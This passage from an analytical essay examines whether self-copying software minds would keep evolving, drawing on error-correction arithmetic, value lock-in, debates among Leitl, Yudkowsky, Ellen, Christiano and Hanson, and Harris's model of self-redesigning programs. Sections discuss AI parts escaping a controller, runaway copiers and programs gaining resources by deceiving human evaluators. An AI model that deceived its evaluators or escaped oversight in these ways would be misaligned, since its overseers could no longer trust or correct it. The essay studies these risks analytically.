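When the error rate is below this threshold, the original type stays in the population alongside its mutants. At higher rates, it dies out and its information is lost.

The terabyte mind has $L = 8\times10^{12}$ bits. If it out-copies its mutants by 10 per cent, so that $s = 1.1$, it can tolerate an error rate of at most about $\ln(1.1)/L$, or one error in 84 trillion bits. A vote of three copies lets through $3\times10^{-12}$ errors per bit, which is far too many. Only about one copy in 26 billion would be exact, so $s$ would have to exceed 26 billion. With a vote of five, 99.992 per cent of copies are exact, so an advantage of 0.008 per cent is enough.

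The formula treats every bit as essential and every mutant as equally less fit than the original. If only one bit in a thousand affects the mind's fitness, $L$ falls to eight billion, and three copies would be enough. If errors are fatal, as in the encryption scheme for nanodevices, no mutants survive to compete with the original program, which persists as long as each program leaves more than one intact copy on average.

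The first living things faced a paradox. Eigen estimated that a molecule could keep only about 100 units intact without repair enzymes, but the instructions for a repair enzyme are much longer than that. A later estimate based on real molecules raised the limit to 7,000 or 8,000 units. Software avoids this paradox because engineers can supply the checking machinery before the first copy is made.

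### Why organisms never reach zero

Selection usually lowers mutation rates, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. If one copy in 50 carries a harmful error, a lineage that halves this rate leaves 1 per cent more healthy offspring. This benefit shrinks as copying improves. If one copy in 50,000 carries a harmful error, halving the rate gains only 0.001 per cent. In a population of 10,000, chance differences in survival, known as drift, outweigh such a small advantage. The geneticist Michael Lynch proposed in 2010 that drift sets a barrier beyond which selection can't improve a trait. Accurate copying also takes organisms time and energy, and in a changing environment, less accurate copying occasionally produces better-adapted offspring.

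A software designer can choose an error-correcting code with the desired error rate, even if the benefit of fewer errors is tiny. Software therefore has no minimum error rate like the one in biology, and some populations of self-copying programs in Arend Hintze's experiments did stop changing.

But competition alone wouldn't push programs all the way to perfect copying. Going from five copies to seven raises the share of exact offspring by about 0.008 per cent. If the two extra copies slow replication by 0.01 per cent, programs with five copies outgrow programs with seven. In a data centre where a million five-copy programs each replicate once per period, about 80 wrong bits would then get through every period. Most would have no effect or do harm, but new ones would keep appearing. Copying can be as perfect as desired, in Atkins's phrase, but someone has to keep wanting more accuracy than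 competition favours, and has to stop faster, less accurate copiers from taking over.

### The case for near-permanent preservation

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many kinds of values perfectly, far into the future. They argue that it would also be feasible to build AGI-based institutions that would, with high probability, competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

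According to *what is lock in*, a collection of definitions, the physicist Riedel had earlier defined values as locked in if an AGI singleton (a single decision-making order with no rival) holds them and they don't change over time.

Formation Research, a group concerned with the risks of lock-in, summarises the technical argument that AGI makes it possible to store complex values digitally, that error correction keeps them accurate, and that storage in many places guards against large accidents. A digital ruler wouldn't need a successor, so it would avoid the changes the group describes in North Korea, where each new leader brought a different personality, state of health and level of competence.

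The arithmetic above supports the part about random errors, since nine copies would be enough for a terabyte to last trillions of years. The greater risk is a single cause that corrupts all the copies. If that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the values have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years. For them to last a trillion years, the yearly chance must be well below one in a trillion, and no one has experience with any institution that could support such a figure. Finnveden and colleagues hold that such institutions would be stable except against worldwide catastrophes or intelligent action, and intelligent action includes every rival that tries to change the copies on purpose. They also claim only that this kind of preservation would be feasible, which doesn't imply that most postbiological minds would choose it.

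Formation Research finds the claim convincing enough to worry about the opposite of what Leitl predicted, a bad lock-in under a digital ruler. To loosen it, the organization proposes adding random noise to the ruler's internal settings, or restarting the ruler at regular intervals so that it must re-establish control. It concedes that noise would probably make the ruler less capable, and that a ruler able to redesign itself could remove a built-in restart.

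### The argument over mutated parts

The dispute about whether error correction would be enough is older than the exchange between Leitl and Atkins. In 1998, Yudkowsky suggested that there might be no competing individuals after a singularity, a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence improves itself far beyond the human level. Leitl asked whether that meant evolution would stop. He expected an ecology of programs, from simple self-copiers comparable to the smallest infectious molecules up to godlike intelligences. He argued that a uniform civilisation would be unstable because sooner or later part of a clone would start to multiply and spread through the rest "like a brush fire".

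Leitl also disliked shared components. Yudkowsky had remarked that the Y2K problem (old programs storing years as two digits) would not have arisen if every date in the world ran through a single module. Leitl replied that a bug in that module would kill everyone who used it, and the descendants of systems with their own working module would take over. His argument adds competition to the problem of correlated faults, but selection requires some systems to have a different module. In a perfectly uniform civilisation, the bug would cause extinction instead.

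Yudkowsky restated Leitl's case more carefully. In his version, if a system tolerates any error and is large enough (his figure was 10^30 calculations per second), error alone will eventually produce a voracious subprocess. The system therefore needs internal defences, but these can mutate too, until the system resembles Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs that compete for computer time. He answered that the complexity of attackers produced by error grows only with the logarithm of computing power, so the complexity of the necessary defence does too.

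He didn't explain the logarithm, but it is simple to derive. A particular pattern of 100 bits turns up by chance about once in 10^30 tries, because 2^100 is about 10^30. A thousand times as many tries adds only ten bits to the length of pattern we can expect to find, so chance alone will never produce a sophisticated computer virus from nothing.

But a mutation alters a mind that already works and may already be able to copy itself. A terabyte has about $3\times10^{25}$ possible pairs of wrong bits, so $10^{30}$ random tries could cover all of them, though only a tiny share of the triples. A designer therefore needs to know whether one or two flipped bits could turn a law-abiding program into a runaway copier. One was enough in the nanobots with a separate shut-off circuit. If an accident requires several independent safeguards to fail together, Yudkowsky's logarithm helps the defender, because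 each new safeguard makes the accident far rarer.

The logarithm also applies only to the first step. Once a faulty program has started to multiply, selection keeps the errors that help it spread, and later errors add to them. The defenders have to catch the program before that happens.

Yudkowsky's answer covered only accidents. It held "in the absence of deliberate attack", and he didn't expect one because he thought at the time that sufficiently intelligent minds would converge on the same objective goals. Leitl assumed competing minds that might try to destroy or consume one another. An intelligent attacker isn't limited to error patterns that chance can produce, so if Leitl was right about the rivals, the logarithm doesn't protect the copies. Yudkowsky had the better argument about accidents, but neither of them gave much reason to believe his own assumption about motives.

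### Can a self-maintaining system stay under control?

Remmelt Ellen, in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, argues that even a singleton would evolve, without any outside attacker. Hardware wears out, so a self-sufficient AI must keep replacing its parts and the machines that make them. Ellen therefore regards the AI as a population of parts. The parts vary physically, and variants that help keep the machinery running become more common. Ellen argues that denying this requires assuming that not one of quadrillions of variants ever has a fitness advantage above zero.

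This holds the other side to too high a standard. As with the encrypted nanodevices, most accidental differences between chips aren't inherited if the factory builds every chip from the same checked blueprint. The exceptions are faults in the tools that make the next tools, like the misplaced atom in Yudkowsky's robot arm. A factory can look for these faults by measuring its products against the blueprint.

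Ellen's point about learning is better. A bit flipped by a cosmic ray is easy to correct, because a static copy shows what the bit should be. But an AI that learns is supposed to change, and no stored copy shows which changes are mistakes. Whether code is harmful may also depend on where it runs. Even the word "kill" in a program's output might refer to a murder, a film title or a vote against a bill. A checksum can confirm that an AI is the same as it was yesterday, but that is of little use if the AI should have learned something in that time.

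Ellen concludes that the AI would need a controller to detect what is happening, model it, simulate the effects, compare them with a standard and correct them. The controller could track only a tiny fraction of the machinery's effects on the world, whereas selection would act on all those that help some part persist. The controller would also have to learn, so it would need a controller of its own, and so on without end.

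A commenter under the essay suggested avoiding the regress by making the core that holds the AI's goals unchangeable. Redundant copies would protect the core, which could check them against one another, and it would direct other systems that learn and adapt but never direct themselves. Ellen responds to such proposals that redundancy works in aircraft software because engineers know in advance what can go wrong, while a learning system will come to behave in ways its safeguards didn't anticipate.

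That is a real difficulty, but it doesn't prove impossibility. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking individual air molecules. Similarly, a controller may be able to prevent selection among its parts without predicting everything they do. It might be enough to control what gets copied, for example by having factories and computers accept only designs that the core has signed. Whether parts could get around this restriction depends on the particular design, and Ellen's general inequality between control and evolution doesn't settle it.

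The speed of evolution also matters, but nobody in the discussion gave a rate. Ellen expects human extinction within hundreds of years at most, because machines need conditions in which people can't live. The essay bases this date on extrapolating the growth of technology's energy use until waste heat makes the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead, which isn't evidence about selection. It doesn't calculate how fast the parts would evolve. Another commenter accepted that a very large system might eventually consist of AIs that aim only to spread, but thought good error correction could delay any measurable effect until after the Sun's death.

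### Immune systems and restraint

A cancer is a lineage of cells that has escaped the body's control. Bodies hold most cancers in check because cells rarely escape and the immune system attacks many that do. Some of Ellen's critics think that a large AI could have similar defences. One participant in these debates pointed out a weakness in the analogy. When a body's defences fail, that body dies, its cancer normally dies with it, and other bodies carry on. A singleton has no others like it to carry on, so its defences would have to work every time, or nearly so.

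Ellen has a different objection. Selection maintains the human immune system because it helps people survive and reproduce, but it would remove a safeguard that people build into an AI for their own benefit, because the safeguard lowers the machinery's fitness. This is a good argument about safeguards for humans, but it doesn't apply to a system that stops its own parts from overrunning the whole, since that system is protecting itself, as a body does. An AI could therefore be very good at suppressing rogue parts and still be dangerous to people.

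Another critic proposed that restraint could be cultural, citing India, where most Hindus have never come to treat cows as food, although eating them might seem advantageous. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, and that cows and humans need much the same environment, while machines and humans wouldn't. He added that nearly all machines would have to show restraint for people to survive.

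He is right that, without enforcement, a few exceptions are enough for rule-breakers to take over. If one part in a million ignores the rules and grows 1 per cent faster per period than the rest, rule-breakers make up half the system after about 1,400 periods. With enforcement, restraint needn't be universal, as long as rule-breakers are removed faster than their share grows. If the police remove 5 per cent of them in each period, and one part in a billion of the system turns into new ones, their share settles at about 25 parts in a billion.

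But policing also selects for rule-breakers that are harder to find, because they leave more copies. A hidden type grows in number if the police catch less than about 1 per cent of it per period. Having few rule-breakers helps, because a small population produces few new types. Even so, the police may have to keep learning, and then they would need checking too.

Restarting the system from a verified archive avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to identify the rule-breakers. If the system restarts every 100 periods, a rule-breaker with a 1 per cent advantage per period can multiply its share only 2.7-fold before it is erased. The restart also erases everything the system learned in those 100 periods, unless someone decides which parts are safe to keep.

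## What changes when replicators redesign themselves?

Checksums and restarts prevent unwanted changes. But Atkins imagined replication that could be "as mutable as desired" as well as perfect, and a replicator that can rewrite itself may have good reasons to do so. Such directed variation could leave selection with nothing to act on, because replicators could copy whatever makes their rivals successful.

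According to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Farmer and Belin suggested in 1991 that artificial organisms might one day take over from people in directing their own evolution. They expected this evolution to be far faster than biology's, because the organisms would pass on acquired traits directly and new features would come from design instead of random variation. Whether natural selection would still play a part is a separate question.

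### The argument from changeability

Atkins didn't develop her phrase into an argument, but it suggests one:

1. Agents can see which methods of getting hardware and making copies work best.
2. Any agent can adopt a better method at little cost.
3. Every agent has a reason to do so, since more hardware helps with almost anything it might want.
4. Everyone therefore soon uses the best known method, and differences in method vanish.
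5. If differences in fitness come from differences in method, they vanish too, and the selection term of the Price equation falls to zero.

The hypothetical data centre shows how well this can work. The fast type F grows by 10 per cent per period and the slow type S by 5 per cent, and F starts with 1 per cent of the places. Suppose that the Ss can now see what the Fs are doing, and that some of the remaining Ss switch to F's method in each period:

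| Ss that switch per period | F's method passes 99% | Final share of the original Fs' descendants |
|---|---|---|
| None | in period 198 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | in about period 170 | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | in period 33 | 1.5% |

In the last row, F's method spreads almost entirely through switching, which would bring it to 99 per cent in 44 periods even if both methods were equally fast. The Fs themselves don't take over, because their advantage disappears before it can compound. So when switching is fast, any unrelated feature the Fs happen to have would barely spread, whereas without switching it would spread to the whole population along with their method.

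Imitation also helps when the better type is very rare. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* proves that Darwinian adaptation, in which individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, can take arbitrarily long if few individuals start with the best behaviour. If F began as one program in a trillion, it would need about 690 periods to reach 99 per cent by growth alone. Agents that can search for better behaviour don't have to wait for a rare type to multiply.

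The first two steps are the weak points. An agent with a better method may hide it, and a method that works in one design may not work in another. Suppose a lineage (a program together with all its descendants) makes a discovery that gives it F's advantage over S, and keeps the discovery secret for ten periods. By the time the others catch up, the lineage has gained 59 per cent on them, and keeps that gain. If it does this repeatedly, it takes over, even though its rivals eventually copy every discovery. Selection would then favour inventiveness and secrecy, unless the others can copy those as well.

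Selection can also stop even if step 4 fails. Suppose that the growth an agent gets from searching for unclaimed hardware falls steadily from 12 per cent when hardly anyone searches to 2 per cent when everyone does, while making better use of its own hardware always brings 7 per cent. Agents that are free to switch will do so until half of them are searching, when both methods bring 7 per cent. Both methods remain in use, but neither makes an agent fitter than the other.

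### One optimum for everyone?

Yudkowsky had defended a much stronger version of this in his 1998 reply to Leitl. He suggested that all singularities might behave identically when seen from outside. For example, they might all expand in every direction at the speed of light, or all dive into black holes. They might then be unable to differ in reproductive success.

His reason was that some problems have one solution so much better than the rest that every process arrives at it. He thought it unlikely that the two best incompatible ways of obtaining computing power would give roughly equal results. He expected one to be far better, so every superintelligence would choose it. He didn't claim to know which one, and pointed out that we can suppose a best way exists without knowing what it is.

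This needs no copying between rivals, since each superintelligence could work out the answer alone. But the claim about the size of the gap is a guess. If two methods give similar results, small differences in circumstances could decide which is better, and neighbours might choose differently. Yudkowsky himself mentioned another reason designs might differ. In competition like that between an immune system and its parasites, being different may be an advantage in itself, because attackers adapt to whatever is common. A superintelligence could not then find the best design without knowing what the others had chosen.

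Identical behaviour would not give all replicators equal success either. If two civilisations expand at the speed of light, the one that starts a million years earlier gets more space. That would be luck rather than selection, since an early start is not a trait that copies inherit. But if the winner's copies inherit its other features, those features become common too. The universe could therefore end up full of whatever the first civilisation happened to want, even without selection among methods of expansion.

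Yudkowsky avoided this conclusion because he believed in objective morality and so expected goals to converge too, "just like pictures of the truth". If they did, it wouldn't matter whose copies were most numerous. Expecting goals to converge goes well beyond the argument from changeability. A mind can improve its methods by learning what works, but he didn't comparably explain how learning a fact would make a mind give up what it wants.

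### Would selection favour some goals?

An agent usually has a reason to adopt better methods but keep its goals. Suppose an agent that wants to prove theorems notices that agents that want to store as many copies of a poem as possible are growing faster. Adopting their methods will give it more hardware for its theorems. If it adopted their goal instead, it might gain the same hardware but would fill it with copies of the poem, which would be a mistake judged by what it wants now.

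An agent may still have reason to change its goals. If rivals can inspect its code, it may get better terms from them by really changing what it wants, for instance by acquiring a desire to keep its treaties. Agents might also agree to merge and serve a compromise between their goals. But an agent makes these changes because they serve its old goals, so there is no reason to expect them to remove all differences between agents' goals.

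When replicators can all copy each other's methods, they differ mostly in their goals. Whether selection acts on those goals depends on whether some lead to faster growth than others.

In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued that among agents that plan far ahead, selection mostly wouldn't favour some goals over others. An agent that wants a universe of happy people will first gather resources and defend itself, just as a rival that wants a universe of its own copies will, because otherwise the rival would expand unchecked. It can spend the resources on happiness later. Animals can't plan this far ahead, so evolution had to give them desires for the particular things that helped them reproduce. Among agents that can, he thought selection favours patience, so the most influential people in a thousand years would be those who today care what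 happens then.

If two agents' holdings grow by 10 per cent per period, but one agent spends 2 per cent of its holdings each period on something it wants now, after 100 periods that agent will have only 13 per cent as much as the other. Goals that only concern the present would therefore lose ground, but it would make no difference whether a patient agent was saving for theorems, poems or happiness.

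Christiano's argument works only if agents can postpone everything their goals require. An agent that wants as many happy minds as possible can expand first, using machines that feel nothing, and create the minds once the competition is over. But an agent that refuses to create workers that suffer, or to take planets from their inhabitants, can't postpone that refusal. The argument is therefore a much better reason to expect patient agents' aims to survive competition than to expect their moral limits to survive it.

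How much a scruple reduces their share of the hardware depends on how much it uses up and how long the race lasts. Suppose two goals are equally common at the start, one of them includes a scruple, and there is a million times as much hardware as the agents are using. If the scruple uses up 0.1 per cent of its agents' holdings each period, those agents have 46 per cent of the hardware when it has all been claimed. They have 18 per cent if it uses up 1 per cent, and about 0.04 per cent if it uses up 5 per cent. A scruple that uses up very little could therefore survive a single race to fill space, but not an endless series of them.

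*Should we expect the future to be good?*, a critique of Christiano, adds that people with unattractive aims can be patient too. In its main example, well-meaning people who care about the far future start as 1 per cent of the population, and fanatics who also care about it start as 0.2 per cent. Both groups spread faster than everyone else, but the fanatics spread 20 per cent faster than the well-meaning group. The well-meaning group grows to just over 20 per cent of the population, then shrinks as the fanatics take over. The rates are invented, and the paper concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead permanently. But it suggests that fanatics would have some lead because they are less willing to respect limits on what they may do.

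According to the critique, patient agents also might not choose growth. People who care about the far future know that a drastic step could ruin it, and they may doubt whether their present values are right, so they have two reasons to hesitate that someone who wants power now lacks. This is a good objection to the claim that selection simply favours caring about the future. Selection favours agents that act as if growth came first, and an agent may do so without thinking about the distant future.

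Robin Hanson, the economist with the example about colonisers, reached the opposite conclusion to Christiano. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he predicted that with enough further evolution, our descendants, biological or artificial, would know that they simply value having more descendants. Human desires are a jumble that once led to reproduction, but he argued that a creature that directly wants descendants can better work out what to do in varied and changing environments. Anyone is free to spend resources on something else, but in his view such tendencies will make up a shrinking share of future behaviour.

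A commenter on *On Evolved Values* agreed with most of this but cautioned against the phrase "more descendants". In biology, helping relatives also counts towards fitness, and what counts in future will depend on how reproduction works. This matters for software because a program can have a thousand identical copies. Their type's fitness is the same whichever copy makes the next one, so selection could favour copies that readily shut down to make room for one another.

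Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes how Hanson's prediction might come true in space. Colonisers that use resources for anything except duplicating themselves and claiming more space might gradually lose out to those that don't, until other goals disappear like the feet of whales. Hanson had set out the condition for this, a lack of coordination, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008). He argues that biologists can predict the rough outlines of life because genes, creatures and tribes compete with little large-scale coordination, and that the same methods might predict our descendants' behaviour if they are equally uncoordinated.

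The disagreement with Christiano is largely about whether the competition ends. If it does, and everyone's holdings are secure afterwards, patient agents can use the resources they have saved without losing their share. If it never ends, an agent that uses any of its resources for its own goal loses share, and an agent that keeps postponing never gets any of what it wanted. The postponing agent's original goal would survive in its code, protected from error, but would never have any effect, so an outside observer couldn't distinguish the agent from one that only wants to copy itself.

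Even then, Hanson's conclusion also requires that agents that want copies for their own sake make more of them than agents that want copies as a means to other goals. They might, if working out the means takes time or sometimes goes wrong. But an agent that has once concluded "grow first" can store that conclusion and act on it directly, so its disadvantage could be tiny. Selection would then need thousands of periods to remove the other goals, as with the 0.1 per cent scruple.

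### Harris's branching tree

The discussion so far assumes that agents find or copy methods. Harris instead models programs that each design their own successors. An early version of this is already possible. According to *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), a system can count as redesigning itself without rewriting its neural network. It must change the surrounding code that determines how the network is used, and later rounds of improvement must be able to start from the versions it keeps.

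Harris argues that the standard model of mutation doesn't fit replicators that redesign themselves. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. One terabyte can hold any of about $7\times10^{2408239965311}$ different programs. Nearly all would crash or do nothing, but Harris expects that many could design successors. He also expects that a line of successors would practically never return to an earlier design, so he represents evolution as a tree that starts from one program and keeps branching.

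Two quantities determine what happens on the tree. The entry $Q_{nm}$ of the design matrix $Q$ is the probability that program $m$, when it produces a successor, produces program $n$. The fitness $f_m$ is the amount of computing power that people give to the descendants of program $m$. It could depend on how well $m$ performs set tasks, or on what people think of it. People control $f$, since they decide what to run, but $Q$ depends only on how the programs themselves work. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ in generation $t$, the next generation contains

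$$y_n(t+1)=\sum_m Q_{nm}\,f_m\,y_m(t)$$

of program $n$. Suppose that the first program has a fitness of 2 and designs program A with probability 0.75 and program B with probability 0.25. One unit of it becomes 1.5 units of A and 0.5 units of B. If A's fitness is 1 and B's is 4, their descendants amount to 1.5 and 2 units in the following generation. B's branch started with a quarter of the population and now has 57 per cent.

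The model so far does not require fitness to rise. Harris's counterexample is a tree with no branches, where each program always designs the same successor, which is less fit than its parent. Fitness might start at 1, then fall to 1/2, then to 1/4, and so on. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero, because only one type exists at any time, and the copying term is always negative.

This example has no rival for selection to favour, but adding rivals wouldn't help if their successors got worse as well. Selection can shift resources towards the least bad branch while bad design still lowers fitness in each generation by more than selection raises it. Harris asks why an AI would design successors less intelligent than itself, and notes that a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards later success. An AI might also misjudge its own designs, especially if the flaws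 appear only several generations later.

### Success in the long run

Because a program's successors may be very different from it, its own fitness is a poor guide to its long-term success. Harris uses the lineage exponent instead. If $Z_n(s)$ is the total amount of program $n$'s descendants after $s$ generations, starting with one unit of $n$, the lineage exponent is

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

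This is the average factor by which the lineage grows per generation. It is the geometric mean, over all generations, of the lineage's mean fitness in each generation, which means multiplying the values together instead of adding them.

Suppose one lineage alternates between a fitness of 1 and 4, while another has a constant fitness of 2.2. The first has a higher ordinary average, 2.5, but it grows fourfold every two generations, which is a factor of 2 per generation, while the second grows by a factor of 2.2. If they start at the same size, the second lineage is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 generations, although it grew more slowly in half of them.

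Harris proves that a program's lineage exponent can't be lower than any descendant's, since the descendant's own descendants are also the program's. In the simplest cases, where every lineage has a well-defined exponent, evolution works by eliminating branches whose exponents fall below the original program's. Such a branch can prosper for a while, but its share eventually shrinks to nothing.

One of Harris's examples shows how severe this can be. Every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit, and the changes halve in size with each generation. The first program has a fitness of 1. After one step up, a lineage can approach a fitness of 2, but after one step down, it can only approach 1, even if all its later steps go up. One step down at any point leaves a lineage with a lower limit than rivals that only stepped up, so in the long run every lineage that ever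 stepped down dies out.

Selection therefore favours programs whose descendants are good at designing good designers. Unlike with exact copiers, present performance isn't enough to identify the eventual winner, because the lineage exponent depends on the whole future of the tree. In some trees the exponent doesn't exist. For example, if fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in blocks, each vastly longer than the one before, the average never converges.

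### Locked copies

Harris then asks what would guarantee that fitness rises. A mild condition is that every program has at least some minimum probability, $\eta$ (eta), of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. A program could satisfy this by sometimes proposing itself as its own successor. If $f^*$ is the highest fitness that any line of descent can reach or approach, the population's long-run growth factor is then at least $\eta f^*$. This guarantee is weak, because with an $\eta$ of 1 per cent the growth factor could be only a hundredth of $f^*$, and mean fitness could still go up and down for ever.

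Harris calls the stronger condition η-locking. Every program must have a probability of at least $\eta$ of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies of itself. If this holds and $f^*$ is finite, mean fitness converges to $f^*$, and the share of programs whose fitness falls short of $f^*$ by any fixed amount shrinks to zero.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose $f^*$ is 2 and $\eta$ is 1 per cent. Even the fittest unlocked program can only double each generation, and at least 1 per cent of its offspring are locked, so its unlocked offspring grow by a factor of at most 1.98. Locked copies with a fitness of 1.99 lose no offspring to redesign, so they grow faster. Sooner or later, some line of descent produces a program with a fitness of 1.99, and its locked copies eventually outgrow both the unlocked programs and all locked copies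 of less fit ones. The same reasoning applies to 1.999 and to any other value below 2.

In Harris's theorem, perfect copying by a minority of programs secures the result of selection, whereas Atkins thought of perfect copying as a way to escape selection. Redesign finds programs fitter than the best one at the start, which exact copying alone could never do. Locked copies preserve these programs even if later designs are worse. Without them, the redesigners might have got worse forever. Locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population.

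The condition is demanding, though, because it applies to every program on the tree, including those able to predict that a locked copy will never invent anything. The people who run the programs could impose it, for instance by reserving a fixed share of their machines for stored copies that they have locked to prevent self-redesign. Without such an operator, each lineage would have to adopt the practice by itself. The theorem also assumes that a program's fitness never changes. If the environment changes, a locked copy can't adapt, and the machines reserved for it would preserve a design suited to the old environment. The theorem also gives no estimate of how many generations convergence would take.

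If fitness has no upper limit, locking still ensures that mean fitness reaches arbitrarily high values, but a large share of the population can be unfit at any given time. This happens if each breakthrough leaves so many offspring that they far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and most of those offspring are unfit. Harris doesn't know whether mean fitness could keep returning to low values in this case. A finite supply of matter and energy limits how many copies any program can leave, so fitness should be bounded in the end, but many breakthroughs might occur before the limit mattered.

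### Deception, and what the model leaves out

Rising fitness is good for people only if fitness goes with usefulness. Harris considers a case in which a program can gain computing power both by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate it:

$$f = f_C + f_D$$

Here $f_C$ is capability's contribution to fitness and $f_D$ is deception's. A program that scores 8 for capability and 0 for deception loses to one that scores 7 and 3. If capability and deception evolve independently, and the locking condition holds with bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their highest reachable values. The surviving programs are as capable as possible and have whatever level of deception adds most to their fitness.

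Much of this follows from the assumption that deception increases fitness without reducing capability. If lying used up computing power that a program needed for its work, the best program might lie only a little. If evaluators caught and penalised most attempts, honest programs could be the fittest. The result does rule out the hope that selection for capability would eliminate deception by itself. Harris provisionally advises basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still find ways to score well without doing the task properly, but deceiving a human evaluator would no longer get them more copies.

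Convergence to the highest fitness may not be enough to protect people, even when fitness and usefulness mostly agree. If the average usefulness of programs varies smoothly with their fitness and is never infinitely bad, the expected benefit to people converges to its value at the highest fitness. But if one unfit program can cause an unlimited catastrophe, people remain at risk even when such programs make up a vanishing share of the population.

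Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond strategically to one another. They also don't react to what people do or change how they design successors when the population changes. Humans control the fitness values $f$ in the model, but the mathematics doesn't depend on who or what sets them, so they could equally describe how much hardware each program obtains for itself. However, the values have to stay fixed, and if programs fought over hardware, the fitness of each would depend on which others were present.

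The tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of earlier ones. A program in Harris's model therefore can't take a better method from a neighbouring branch, which the argument from changeability assumes agents will do. Harris's results don't refute that argument, because they describe populations in which every lineage has to make its own discoveries. In those populations, a successful method and its inventors' goals spread together. When rivals can copy the method, as in the data centre where one S in ten switches each period, it can take over while its inventors' descendants remain a small minority.

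## What is scarce after a singularity?

A better method of getting hardware matters only while hardware is hard to get. In her reply to Leitl, Atkins guessed that resources after a singularity would be "about as limited as raw energy and matter", and that minds would have to gather them at the speed of physical processes rather than computation. She therefore conceded that AIs would compete for everything within easy reach, including the memory and processors they ran on.

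A resource can be scarce because of an absolute limit on how much exists or can ever be reached, an access limit on how much arrives each year, or too many claimants for the supply. A desert town above an enormous aquifer may still be short of water because its pump is slow or because the town has outgrown the pump.

Software replicators would reach the access limit first, running out of hardware while nearly all the matter in the solar system was still untouched. A mind that fills one terabyte takes 80 seconds to cross a link that carries 100 gigabits per second. If every copy sends itself on over such a link, one mind becomes a million in 27 minutes, far less time than it takes to build a data centre. A thousand times as much empty hardware would delay the shortage by only 13 minutes.

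### From today's power supply to a galaxy's

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, 1.7 per cent more than in 2024. Spread over the year, that is about 1.9×10^13 watts. The Sun emits about 3.8×10^26 watts, going by the nominal value of the International Astronomical Union, or IAU (2015). That is 20 trillion times as much, but it is only 44 doublings away:

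$$\log_2\frac{3.8\times10^{26}}{1.9\times10^{13}}\approx 44$$

| Source of power | Watts | Doublings from today | Time at 1.7% per year | Time at one doubling per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7×10^17 | 13 | 540 years | 13 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8×10^26 | 44 | 1,800 years | 3.7 years |
| 100 billion stars like the Sun | 3.8×10^37 | 81 | 3,300 years | 6.7 years |

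Most stars in our galaxy are dimmer than the Sun, so about 80 doublings is a fair figure for the galaxy's real output. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reports that Hanson thought an economy of superhuman minds might double monthly or even weekly, so one doubling per month may be less far-fetched than it looks.

The physicist Thomas Murphy does a similar calculation in *Limits to economic growth*, with energy use growing 2.3 per cent per year, or tenfold per century. At that rate, we would use the Sun's entire output in 1,300 years and that of all the galaxy's stars 1,100 years later. He argues from this that such growth can't continue, since even light needs 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

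Suppose colonists leave Earth in every direction at the speed of light and find matter evenly spread through space. After $t$ years, they have reached everything within $t$ light years, a sphere whose volume is proportional to $t^3$. The sphere's annual growth rate is therefore about $3/t$, which is 1 per cent in year 300, 0.1 per cent in year 3,000 and 0.003 per cent in year 100,000. A population that keeps growing by 1 per cent per year grows faster than the sphere from year 300 on. Between year 300 and year 3,000, the sphere's volume increases 1,000-fold and the population about 470 billion-fold. A population that grows more slowly also starts to outpace the sphere, but later, because any constant positive growth rate eventually exceeds $3/t$.

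The expansion of the universe also sets an absolute limit on resources. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, estimates that no one could ever collect matter from further than about 5 billion parsecs, or 16 billion light years, because expansion carries it out of reach. But replicators that double every month, or every 80 seconds, would be short of resources long before they reached that limit.

### The minimum price of computing

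Perhaps the same energy could support ever more minds if computers kept getting more efficient. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer found a limit to this. Erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ releases at least

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this comes to about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules. If today's computers used a billion times the minimum, 30 doublings of efficiency would remain, and after that more computing of this kind would need more energy or colder machines.

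Suppose running a mind means erasing 10^16 bits per second. The Sun's whole output could then power at most about 1.3×10^31 such minds at room temperature. A single mind could reach that number in only about 103 doublings, which would take under two and a half hours if the hardware already existed and every mind copied itself every 80 seconds.

Colder computers can do more with each joule, but they need more surface to shed their heat, since the power a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. A shell around the Sun at 300 kelvin would need a radius about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun to radiate all the Sun's output. At 30 kelvin, the same energy would erase ten times as many bits, but the shell would need a radius 100 times as large, and signals would take two days to cross it.

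Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a reversible computer, which can run each step backwards, avoids most but not all erasure. A program that copies itself into used memory must erase the old contents, and the error correction that keeps copies identical must discard a record of each error. The limit therefore doesn't determine how many minds a star can support, but it does show that a mind that keeps overwriting its memory will always need some energy to run.

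### Why cheap copying makes copies poor

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until food per person falls to what people need to survive. In recent centuries, human births have been too slow for this, and wealth per person has risen. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argued that copyable minds would push wealth per person back down to subsistence. His "uploads" are computer models of particular human brains, built from scans so detailed that nobody needs to understand how the brain thinks.

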